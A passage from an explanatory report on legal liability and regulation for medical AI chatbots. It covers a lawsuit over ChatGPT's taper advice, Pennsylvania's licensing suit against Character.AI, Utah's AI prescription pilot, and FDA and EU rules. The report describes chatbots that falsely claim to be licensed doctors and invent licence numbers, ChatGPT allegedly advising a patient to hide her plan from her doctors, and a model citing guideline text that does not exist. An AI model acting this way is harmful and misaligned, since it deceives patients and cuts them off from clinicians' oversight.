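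The taskforce also suggests that courts should look for carelessness in how a chatbot was designed, tested and deployed, rather than in the false statement itself. This is nearly the opposite of the malpractice approach. A developer could be liable for harm that its AI causes by acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. An English court hearing Wan's case would therefore focus less on whether a neurologist would have written the "low-power mode" reply than on what OpenAI knew about long conversations when it kept GPT-4o available.

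## The case for requiring a licence or approval before AI gives medical advice

Even if Bowen Wan's parents win everything they have asked for, the judgment will come long after their daughter's death. Medicine normally requires permission in advance. The company that developed lamotrigine had to satisfy the FDA that the drug was safe and effective before selling it. Nicholas Poolos needed a licence to prescribe it and a pharmacist needed one to dispense it, but nobody had to approve the schedule for coming off it.

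Requiring approval first also changes who has to prove what. Her parents must show that ChatGPT probably caused a particular death, whereas a company applying for permission would have to show that its chatbot handles questions about stopping medicines acceptably, and any doubt would count against the company. In the US, states license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA approves the products they use. A chatbot that gives medical advice fits awkwardly into either system because it is a product that does a doctor's work.

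### What counts as practising medicine

Each state has its own definition of practising medicine. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition without a licence, or to advertise that one does. Washington, where Wan lived, defines it more broadly, to include offering to "advise" on a disease. States usually apply the law of the place where the patient is, which is why doctors need a local licence for video consultations. Wan was in Seattle and Scott Winters in Florida, so lawyers who rely on section 2052 in San Francisco will have to explain why a California statute covers people in other states. They can argue that OpenAI acted from California.

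A state can prosecute unlicensed practice or ask a court to stop it. A patient usually can't sue over the missing licence, but can cite it in a negligence suit under a doctrine called negligence per se. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a safety law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. Washington courts treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

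Courts have rejected such claims before. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said that an unlicensed chiropractor's treatment had paralysed her, and New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence did not show that he had treated her badly. The state's legislature later changed the rule, but OpenAI can make the same argument elsewhere, since a licence would not have changed ChatGPT's replies. Wan's parents can answer that a licensed specialist has said he would never have given that advice. But they would then be proving malpractice in the ordinary way, and the licensing law would mainly help them by holding OpenAI to the standard of a doctor rather than a software company.

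OpenAI could not have applied for a medical licence, because medical boards license only people who have been through medical school, and California bars ordinary companies from practising medicine. If applied strictly, existing law would ban chatbots from doing much of what people now use them for.

### Laws against posing as a clinician

State legislators have mostly targeted a narrower problem, software presented as a doctor or therapist. California's section 4999.9, in force since January 2026, forbids wording in an AI system's advertising or output that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. It applies to both developers and deployers, and the boards that license health professionals enforce it.

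ArentFox Schiff lists Delaware's HB 191 and Tennessee's SB 1580 among new laws that might apply to AI tools that diagnose people or recommend treatment. Tennessee's law is narrower than this description, because it forbids companies to present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Other states restrict the service itself as well as how it is presented. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* names California, Illinois, Nevada and Utah as states that restrict or prohibit unlicensed mental health services. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI alone, however they describe the software.

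A ban on false titles does little to address the Wan case, where the parents complain that ChatGPT did a doctor's work, because a chatbot can write a taper schedule without claiming a medical degree. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* similarly criticises the California law for setting no standard for the advice itself. It also reports that the share of AI medical answers carrying a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Section 4999.9 doesn't require a disclaimer. Winters faces a further obstacle in invoking the section because his embolism occurred in July 2025, before it took effect.

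The clearest use of licensing law so far is Pennsylvania's suit, filed on 1 May 2026, against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. A state investigator messaged a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to Michigan Public (2026), the investigator described feeling sad and empty, and the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It allegedly said it had trained at Imperial College London and was licensed in Pennsylvania, and it gave a false licence number.

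The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes a statute that lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. As in the states' deception suits against OpenAI, the state avoids the problem of causation, but a win would not compensate patients. The Shapiro Administration, the state governor's office, has asked for a preliminary injunction and has set up a 12-member task force and a line for complaints about bots that may be practising without a licence. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Character.AI labels its characters as fiction, and it will presumably argue that nobody mistakes a role-playing character for a psychiatrist.

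The suit doesn't seem to have deterred other companies much. A month later, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) described how a reporter tried the same approach on other platforms. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted.

Kentucky's attorney general had sued Character Technologies in January. Etkin and Joralemon report allegations that the company exposed children to harmful interactions and that some characters called themselves licensed mental health professionals while advising minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes Kentucky's case as a consumer-protection claim. Kentucky's case therefore depends on whether the company treated its customers unfairly. Only Pennsylvania's case,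 which depends on whether the company practised medicine, would address who may give medical advice.

### Licensing the software itself

Some officials would prefer to create a licence that software can earn. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, outlines a version modelled on how doctors qualify. The FDA would evaluate the system's training. The state would then monitor the system through a "digital residency", named after the supervised years that new doctors spend in hospitals, and the licensing division would oversee it afterwards. The slides present this as a hypothesis, set no pass mark and list alternatives, including AI that works under a collaborating physician and AI that qualifies through monitored clinical trials.

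The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA approves or clears it. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January unless it passes first.

In licensing medical AI, a supervised period like a doctor's residency seems more important than a written exam. Language models have achieved passing scores on US medical licensing exam questions since 2023, so a written test would exclude few of them. Supervised practice would test whether the software asks the right questions when a real person leaves things out.

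The disciplinary side of medical licensing would be harder to copy for AI. When a board suspends a doctor, a few thousand patients have to find another doctor. Suspending a chatbot would cut off all its users at once, and a board might hesitate to do that even with good evidence. When subscribers complained about losing GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back within days, and a regulator would face the same complaints.

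### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any other state towards letting software do work that requires a licence. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specified rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allowed a 12-month test, with one possible extension, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The service started around the new year.

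A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. The software is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

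The agreement listed 192 drugs. Many are as mild as vitamin D, but a mistake with some of the others can kill, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Lamotrigine isn't on the list, and Wan wanted a different dose. Either reason would have ruled out her request, so even a complete success in Utah would provide little evidence about the kind of advice she was getting.

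Supervision loosens in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be much laxer than the terms the company signed.

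Utah agreed not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also promised not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber on an AI renewal and never dealt with the patient. Everyone keeps the right to sue, so a harmed patient can still go to court, and Doctronic must cover the state's costs if a claim arises. But the named doctor no longer faces the risk to their licence that normally comes with prescribing.

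It is less clear what the patient would win in court. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state's list of improvements to the pilot now includes changes to those terms to clarify liability. Doctronic says it has the first malpractice insurance policy for an AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). In the same report, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not worked out whether the company takes on the responsibility of the doctor who would normally sign.

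Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Doctors thought 31% of the requests the software declined could have been approved. On these figures the software erred towards caution, as a medical product should. It was too cautious in about 9% of all requests and possibly too permissive in about 2%.

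There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, though the state has started an independent check. The physicians also judged each case using the information the software had collected, so they could not easily notice a question it should have asked. A patient's full medical record would help them spot such gaps. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the record a condition of the pilot, and the state now lists better use of records among its changes.

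The evidence from before the launch was more limited. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, some weaknesses that outside testers had found by deliberately attacking the system, and no robust evidence yet that patients benefit.

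The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that every refill is a chance to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the patient still needs the drug. The next day the Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first phase, which the pilot was still in after seven months. The board's objection will be stronger once doctors no longer approve every renewal.

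Utah's programme is growing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion's software, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, must hand over to a human at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state briefed its medical board.

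### Approval as a medical device

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law doesn't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene.

The FDA can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The agency infers this intended use from the maker's claims and advertising, and from how the maker designs and sells the product. The same language model could therefore be a medical device in an app sold for managing epilepsy but not in a general assistant, even if it gave the same answer in both.

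Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. To qualify, the software must not process medical images or signals, and it must support a health professional and let that professional check the basis for its recommendation. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on applying these conditions is looser than the 2022 version, which generally treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules on such software where only one option makes clinical sense.

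ChatGPT can't use this exemption when it talks to patients, because they aren't health professionals. But OpenAI needs an exemption only if ChatGPT counts as a medical device, and the company avoids that classification through how it describes the product. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, a version that can draw on a user's medical records, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

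The FDA doesn't have to accept a company's claim that its product isn't a medical device. In July 2025 it told Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, that a feature estimating blood pressure was a medical device, although Whoop marketed it for wellness. The agency could reason the same way about a chatbot whose maker invites people to upload their health records and advertises how well it answers health questions. It seems reluctant to do so, because its January 2026 guidance on wellness products is more lenient toward features like Whoop's.

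In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot built on generative AI, meaning software that composes new text or images. The committee discussed it first as a prescription product for adults with depression, then in versions with less supervision or for younger patients. Members saw some promise in it for people who can't get a therapist. They wanted users to be able to reach a human in a crisis and the product to be monitored after launch, and they worried more about versions with less clinician involvement. By then the FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, but none was a generative AI product for mental health. The committee's advice isn't binding, and a device maker that followed it would still be competing with general chatbots that hadn't.

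### The European rules

European device law has the same gap. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a maker's labels, instructions and promotional material determine a product's intended purpose. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs an assessment by an outside body before sale, and the strictest class covers software whose errors could cause death. An app sold for tapering epilepsy drugs would probably fall into that class, but a general chatbot that does the same thing on request probably would not if its company disclaims any medical purpose.

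The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that depend on how risky a use is. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main ones.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models document them, and assess serious risks for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |
| Chatbots tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage of patients, meet standards for testing, accuracy and human oversight | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
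| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment meets the same standards | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

A chatbot user in Lyon can expect to be told that they are talking to a machine, but whether anyone has checked its medical advice beforehand still depends mostly on what the company says the product is for.

### Software that changes after approval

A drug stays the same after approval, while a chatbot may change every few weeks. If each change needed a new review, patients would be stuck with old versions, which are often worse. OpenAI's defence of its record since Wan's death relies on its newer models being better.

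For devices, the FDA's 2024 guidance partly addresses the problem of changes after approval. A maker can submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each one must pass, and then make those changes without seeking approval again. This suits a small app company less well than a company that controls its own model, because the developer that supplies the app company's model can alter or withdraw it.

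A milder form of the problem has arisen in Utah. After doctors judged some of the software's refusals too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, but the 91% agreement rate describes the system before tuning, and a company with a commercial interest in approvals shouldn't apply the old figure to the new version. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every change would deal with most of this at little cost.

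### Information and advice

A neurologist needs a licence and a book about epilepsy doesn't, so a licensing rule has to define where between the two permission becomes necessary, much as a malpractice standard has to define when it applies. The Petrie-Flom Center's article on illicit drugs warns that refusing to discuss drug interactions at all would send people to worse sources.

The article suggests a distinction between acts and information that already applies to doctors. Federal law forbids a physician to prescribe heroin but not to tell a patient who uses it how to avoid an overdose. Applied to AI, this distinction would require a licence for acts but not for information. Utah's prescription renewals are clearly acts, since a pharmacy fills them. Wan's schedule was only information, so it would go unregulated, although it did more harm than most prescriptions.

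A better rule for Wan's case would distinguish facts about a drug from instructions to a particular patient. Telling Wan to take none of the drug tomorrow, given her dose and symptoms, is the kind of instruction her neurologist is licensed to give. Some cases in between will be hard, but courts already decide similar ones involving herbalists, nutrition coaches and pharmacists.

Companies may reply that the First Amendment protects even personal advice. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court rejected this kind of argument when it upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a local licence before consulting patients by video. The judges reasoned that states have regulated medical practice for centuries. The ruling would help a state defend a licensing rule for individual consultations much more than a law that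 stopped chatbots from explaining epilepsy drugs in general.

### Who benefits from the barrier

Doctors have an interest in keeping competitors out, and doctors and physician assistants wrote the letter against Doctronic. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. He may be right, but his members would also lose work to AI. Keeping competitors out also makes patients wait longer for care. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

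The suspicion has some basis in history. North Carolina's dental board, run mostly by dentists, once ordered shops and kiosks to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. One remedy is that a board of clinicians can provide medical criticism while officials who don't compete with the applicant make the decision. Utah does roughly this, since its medical board only advises, but the state would have had less trouble that spring if it had asked the board before the launch.

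An expensive approval process might also protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. OpenAI, which Wan's parents are suing, can afford years of trials, but a three-person charity can't. Fees and evidence requirements that scale with the number of users would help.

### Approval as a shield

The objection that should worry injured patients most is that approval could block some of their claims against the maker. Charles Riegel was badly hurt in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that federal law therefore blocked his claims about its design and warnings. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements. If ChatGPT had gone through the same review, Wan's parents might have lost their design-defect claim before reaching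 a jury.

The bar on lawsuits doesn't apply to every authorised device. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that this clearance generally leaves patients free to sue, because the FDA has compared the device with an older one without fully reviewing its safety. Uncomfortably, this means patients are less able to sue over the devices that the FDA reviews most thoroughly, even when that review misses a problem.

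European law avoids the problem because a certified device can still be defective under the product liability directive. The maker has other defences, but following the rules is a complete defence only if the defect came from obeying a mandatory legal requirement. Utah avoided the problem with a contract clause that preserves every injured person's remedies. Congress could put a similar clause in any law on medical chatbots. A company could then show a jury its approval as evidence of care, but the jury could still find it careless.

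## The case for keeping clinicians responsible

Some lawyers and ethicists think a clinician who knows the patient should stay responsible for treatment decisions, whatever software contributed to them. They reason that a regulator that approves a chatbot never meets the patient, and that a lawsuit comes too late to supply what the clinician knows. Nicholas Poolos, for example, could see at once what was wrong with Bowen Wan's plan to come off lamotrigine because he knew her history and knew the drug was working. He could also have ordered a test of how much of it was in her blood.

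Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, defends this view for AI that assists a doctor. The doctor treats the AI's recommendation as one input, much like a test result, and is primarily liable for the decision. She can defend herself by showing that she used the tool properly or had good reason not to use it, but she can't attribute the decision to the software. The patient then always has an identifiable person to question and, if necessary, sue.

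This works less well for direct advice, because Wan's doctors never decided that she should stop her drug. The law can hold them responsible only for failing to do something they should have done, such as finding out about the decision.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

US law already relies on clinicians in this way for drug warnings. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing clinician. For example, the maker of lamotrigine tells doctors about the danger of stopping the drug suddenly, and the doctors have to tell their patients. Etkin and Joralemon explain that if a doctor doesn't, the patient's claim is for malpractice or lack of informed consent, not product liability.

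Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, identifies two rationales for the doctrine. First, a doctor has the training to judge how a general warning applies to a particular patient. Second, when courts developed the rule, makers had no workable way to warn each patient, and the warning might not have helped much.

Neither rationale applies if no clinician is involved. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby in Texas developed polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her Wyeth's oral vaccine. No doctor had weighed the risks for her, so a federal appeals court held that Wyeth should have made sure the warning reached her parents. OpenAI is in a similar position when its chatbot advises patients directly. It gave Poolos no warning to pass on, and it could have included one in any reply to Wan. Having a neurologist shouldn't weaken her case against the company, because he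 did not review the chatbot's advice before she received it.

The doctrine may still protect a company whose software advises doctors in a hospital. Xu thinks it fits badly even there, because it assumes that the doctor is well placed to judge the product's risks. A language model can support a false recommendation with fluent, invented evidence, and its developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect this.

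California's Supreme Court has also made the doctrine less of an obstacle for patients. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a medical device case, it held that a patient need not prove that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's recommendation. The patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. EU countries have no exact equivalent of the doctrine and generally rely on professional negligence and the product liability directive.

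### A duty to ask about AI advice

Etkin and Joralemon argue that the advice chatbots give directly to patients may also change doctors' duties under ordinary malpractice law. As courts come to expect doctors to anticipate chatbot advice about medicines, a doctor who never asks patients about it may fall below the standard of care.

Clinicians already have to ask patients what they take, a process called medication reconciliation. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, expects this to include over-the-counter products, supplements and herbal remedies. The existing duty therefore covers a supplement that a patient started on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon say the process doesn't fully capture medicines patients are only considering, treatments they have dropped because of AI advice, or diagnoses they have reached with a chatbot's help.

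Dropped treatments are a doubtful example, since a clinician who goes through the medication list carefully will ask whether the patient still takes each drug. But those questions cover only what the patient is doing now. The day before Wan began her taper, she could have answered them all truthfully without revealing that she planned to stop.

The proposed remedy is to ask patients at intake, "have you used an AI chatbot for advice about your medications or symptoms?" The clinician would assess the chatbot's advice independently and record why she accepted or rejected it. Waiting for patients to raise the subject doesn't seem to work, since nearly a third of the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey had never heard a patient do so. Etkin and Joralemon also cite research showing that patients disclose their use of herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time,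 often because nobody asks.

Doctors probably already have a narrower duty to correct inaccurate AI advice that they hear about. In MedCity News' *What Happens When Patients Trust AI Over Their Doctor?*, the health lawyer Meghan O'Connor says that a doctor who fails to do so could face a malpractice claim. On its own, this duty gives doctors an incentive not to ask patients about AI advice, because they can't be at fault for failing to correct something they never heard. A duty to ask would remove that incentive.

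If a patient sued over the missing question, an expert witness could still say in the doctor's defence, probably truthfully, that most doctors don't ask about chatbots yet. Washington, where Poolos practises, is one of the few places where that might not decide the case. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and it could have saved her sight. Adding a question about chatbots to a form would cost even less. The decision was controversial, but Washington law still holds providers to what a reasonably prudent provider would do, which isn't always what most providers do.

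### Would asking have saved Bowen Wan?

By late January 2026, a question on a form probably wouldn't have helped, because Wan was hiding the plan, allegedly on ChatGPT's advice. A patient who declines a blood test that would expose her might also tick "no" on a form. To win a suit against her doctors, her parents would have to prove that she would have answered honestly and then taken the doctors' advice. The defence could show the jury her messages about distrusting doctors.

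Asking about chatbot use earlier would have been more likely to help. Wan used ChatGPT to draft her request to Poolos about the antidepressant before she had any plan to stop lamotrigine. If he had learned then that a chatbot was helping her negotiate her doses, he could have explained the danger while she was still discussing them with him, and asked again at later visits. The question seems more useful as a routine part of visits than as a way to catch someone who has decided to hide something.

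Many patients would also answer yes, and no doctor could have read everything that Wan sent to ChatGPT. Doctors could identify most of the cases that deserve their time by then asking whether the patient has changed a treatment, or plans to, because of the AI's advice. None of this helps people who use a chatbot because they have no doctor.

A duty to ask could even cost some families money. In California, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the damages for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a daughter's company, and jurors can assign shares to people who haven't been sued. If failing to ask counted as negligence, OpenAI could argue that Wan's doctors were partly to blame. If the jury agreed, her parents could not collect the doctors' share of those damages from OpenAI.

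### A duty to use AI

Doctors may also come under pressure to use AI. Etkin and Joralemon cite the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, who in 2019 discussed how the standard of care might come to require doctors to consult it. A doctor who missed a dangerous drug interaction could then be negligent for not running software that would have flagged it.

That would be a reasonable rule for a tool that has proved effective at the task in question. Iong worries that the rule would also encourage doctors to follow AI against their own judgement, because they would know that a court might later compare their decision with the AI's. Doctors could be required to consult the software without being required to follow it, but a doctor who overrides a correct recommendation will find that distinction hard to explain to a jury.

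### How clinicians and the public divide the blame

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, who would be responsible if an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. They described four situations:

| What the AI did | AI had low confidence | AI had high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed without stating its confidence or asking for review | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
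| Stated its confidence and sent the case to a clinician, who agreed and recorded why | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |

For each scenario, respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. On average, they rated the organisations as more responsible than the individuals in every scenario, though the gap was smallest in scenario 3.

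This comparison understates how responsible respondents thought clinicians were, because it averages the clinicians' ratings with the patient's. The patient's ratings were the lowest throughout, even though the patient had consented to the AI. When LaRocco and colleagues chart each party separately, the organisations' ratings are no longer clearly higher than the clinicians' once the AI has sent the case for review. Respondents seem to have assigned substantial responsibility to a colleague who signed off on a bad prescription.

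The AI's confidence had a smaller effect. When the software prescribed without review, respondents assigned the AI company 0.29 points more responsibility if the AI's confidence was high rather than low. When a clinician approved the prescription, they assigned the clinician 0.16 points less responsibility if the AI was confident. LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know the AI is unsure, but a 0.16-point difference is weak evidence for that.

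Clinicians also have an interest in how people divide this blame, and most of the respondents came from one university hospital system. Jurors may see things differently. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, they were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. If real jurors think the same way, following the AI is often legally safer for a doctor.

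### Blame without control

Many clinicians fear that they will take the blame for systems they can neither inspect nor control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of LaRocco and colleagues' respondents wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." Only 5% of the respondents thought the AI company should set the level of uncertainty at which its software hands a case to a clinician. Most of the 24 cancer doctors interviewed for *Perceptions and Attitudes of Chinese Oncologists Toward Endorsing AI-Driven Chatbots* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) worried about liability merely for recommending a chatbot.

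The fear has some basis. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) points out that an injured patient may sue the doctor even when the software was at fault, because defects in complex software are hard to prove. It cites a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. In Europe, the new directive's presumptions about proof may weaken the incentive to sue the doctor instead.

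Xu illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A cardiologist asks a hospital's language model what dose of the blood thinner apixaban to give an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. The label recommends halving the usual dose for patients who meet two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. The model recommends the full dose anyway and cites guideline language that doesn't exist. The cardiologist, short of time, approves it, and the patient has a severe bleed. Xu says current law would hold the cardiologist primarily liable for not checking the citation, although the fabricated evidence made the error convincing.

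The example is weaker than Xu intends. The criteria are on the drug's label, and a cardiologist could check them in a minute, so it seems fair to expect her to. The objection is stronger where checking would mean redoing the AI's work, as when the software has summarised a thousand pages of records and left out an allergy. Asking the software for an explanation may not help, because, as Xu notes, the explanation is more output from the same model.

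The objection is much weaker against a duty to ask about direct advice. Poolos had no control over ChatGPT, but he could control whether he asked Wan about it, and he would be responsible only for that.

### Sharing the cost

One reply is to divide liability according to how much control the clinician actually had. Under a scheme that Xu presents as untested, a developer would share liability for a recommendation that a clinician had approved if the recommendation was false and dangerous, invented evidence made it persuasive, and the clinician could not realistically have checked it. If clinicians approved nearly everything a system produced, a court could treat the system as acting on its own, regardless of how the hospital's procedures described it.

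Shared liability is fairer to doctors, but it can make them less careful. Wei and colleagues show why with a simple model. An AI gives a diagnosis without reasons, and the diagnosis is correct with probability *p*. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis bears the whole loss, *L*. A doctor who accepts a wrong one bears only a fraction of it, *s*, because the manufacturer may pay the rest. Her expected loss is *pL* if she rejects the diagnosis and (1 − *p*)*sL* if she accepts it, so accepting costs her less whenever

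*p* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

A doctor who expects to bear half the loss should therefore accept any diagnosis with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If she expects to bear a fifth, the threshold falls to one in six. Only a doctor who expects to bear the whole loss has the threshold a patient would want, which is one half.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a system with such low accuracy is unlikely to reach the market. The incentive could still do harm when a generally accurate system is probably wrong about one patient and the doctor has noticed. The model leaves out conscience and reputation, which presumably restrain most doctors. Wei and colleagues propose software that gives reasons a doctor can assess, as a colleague would. This depends on the reasons being genuine, and Xu doubts that those given by language models are.

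Contracts can also protect clinicians. A hospital can require the software company to indemnify it, which means covering what the hospital has to pay if the software causes harm. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a two-doctor practice may have to accept the company's standard terms. Even with an indemnity, the hospital is covered only up to the amount the company can pay.

Iong would place more of the responsibility on the health system. Some legal scholars argue that a hospital's duty to provide safe care is non-delegable, so it stays liable even if it uses a machine for the task. For AI that acts without a clinician's review, Iong goes further and would make the organisation that deploys it strictly liable, backed by insurance. The developer would remain liable for defects and would have to keep monitoring the system after selling it.

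Hospital liability puts responsibility on the party that chose the software and can test it on its own patients, which an individual doctor usually can't do. Iong concedes that hospitals might respond by avoiding useful tools. Some hospitals will also have changed the software by rewriting its instructions or adding their own documents, which Xu notes could complicate a claim against the developer.

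Indemnities and hospital liability depend on a health system having bought or deployed the AI. Wan used ChatGPT at home, under terms she had accepted herself.

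## The case for leaving the choice and the risk with the patient

Those terms support an argument that Wan should answer for what happened. She was an adult with a specialist whose objections she could predict, and she went ahead anyway. On this view, people should be free to take advice from any source and bear the consequences when it turns out badly.

Medical law has long protected patients' freedom to choose. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has the right to decide what happens to their own body, and US courts now let competent patients refuse even treatment that keeps them alive. If Wan had told Poolos she was stopping lamotrigine, he could have argued with her, but he couldn't have made her take it.

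The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes further in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). She argues that if doctors may not force a drug on a patient for her own good, officials may not keep one from her for the same reason. The patient knows best how a medical risk compares with everything else in her life. Wan's reasons for stopping fit this argument quite well, since a neurologist has no special knowledge of how much Wan's job and visa should matter to her.

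### Patients who want the tools

Patient advocates tend to make a more practical case. In March 2024 Grace Cordovano, a professional patient advocate, heard a speaker on a panel of physicians claim that AI would transform medicine more easily without patients. She told the blog Health Populi that patients were already building their own AI tools because "no one is coming to save us". She and Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who campaigns for patients' access to information, promoted the hashtag #PatientsUseAI. Their examples range from sorting out medical bills, which carries little risk, to diagnosis and researching treatments.

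Some patients have clearly benefited. In 2023 an American mother, Courtney, told the TV programme *Today* that her son Alex had seen 17 doctors in three years about chronic pain. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue pins the spinal cord and stretches it as a child grows. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. In 2025 Lauren Bannon said ChatGPT had suggested she might have a thyroid disease that her doctors hadn't considered. She insisted on a test, and follow-up scans found cancer.

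Alex's mother and Bannon both took the chatbot's suggestion to a doctor who could check it, so their stories support using AI to question doctors more than using it to avoid them. The stories also don't show how often this works, because the news rarely covers patients who see several doctors about a suggestion that turns out to be wrong.

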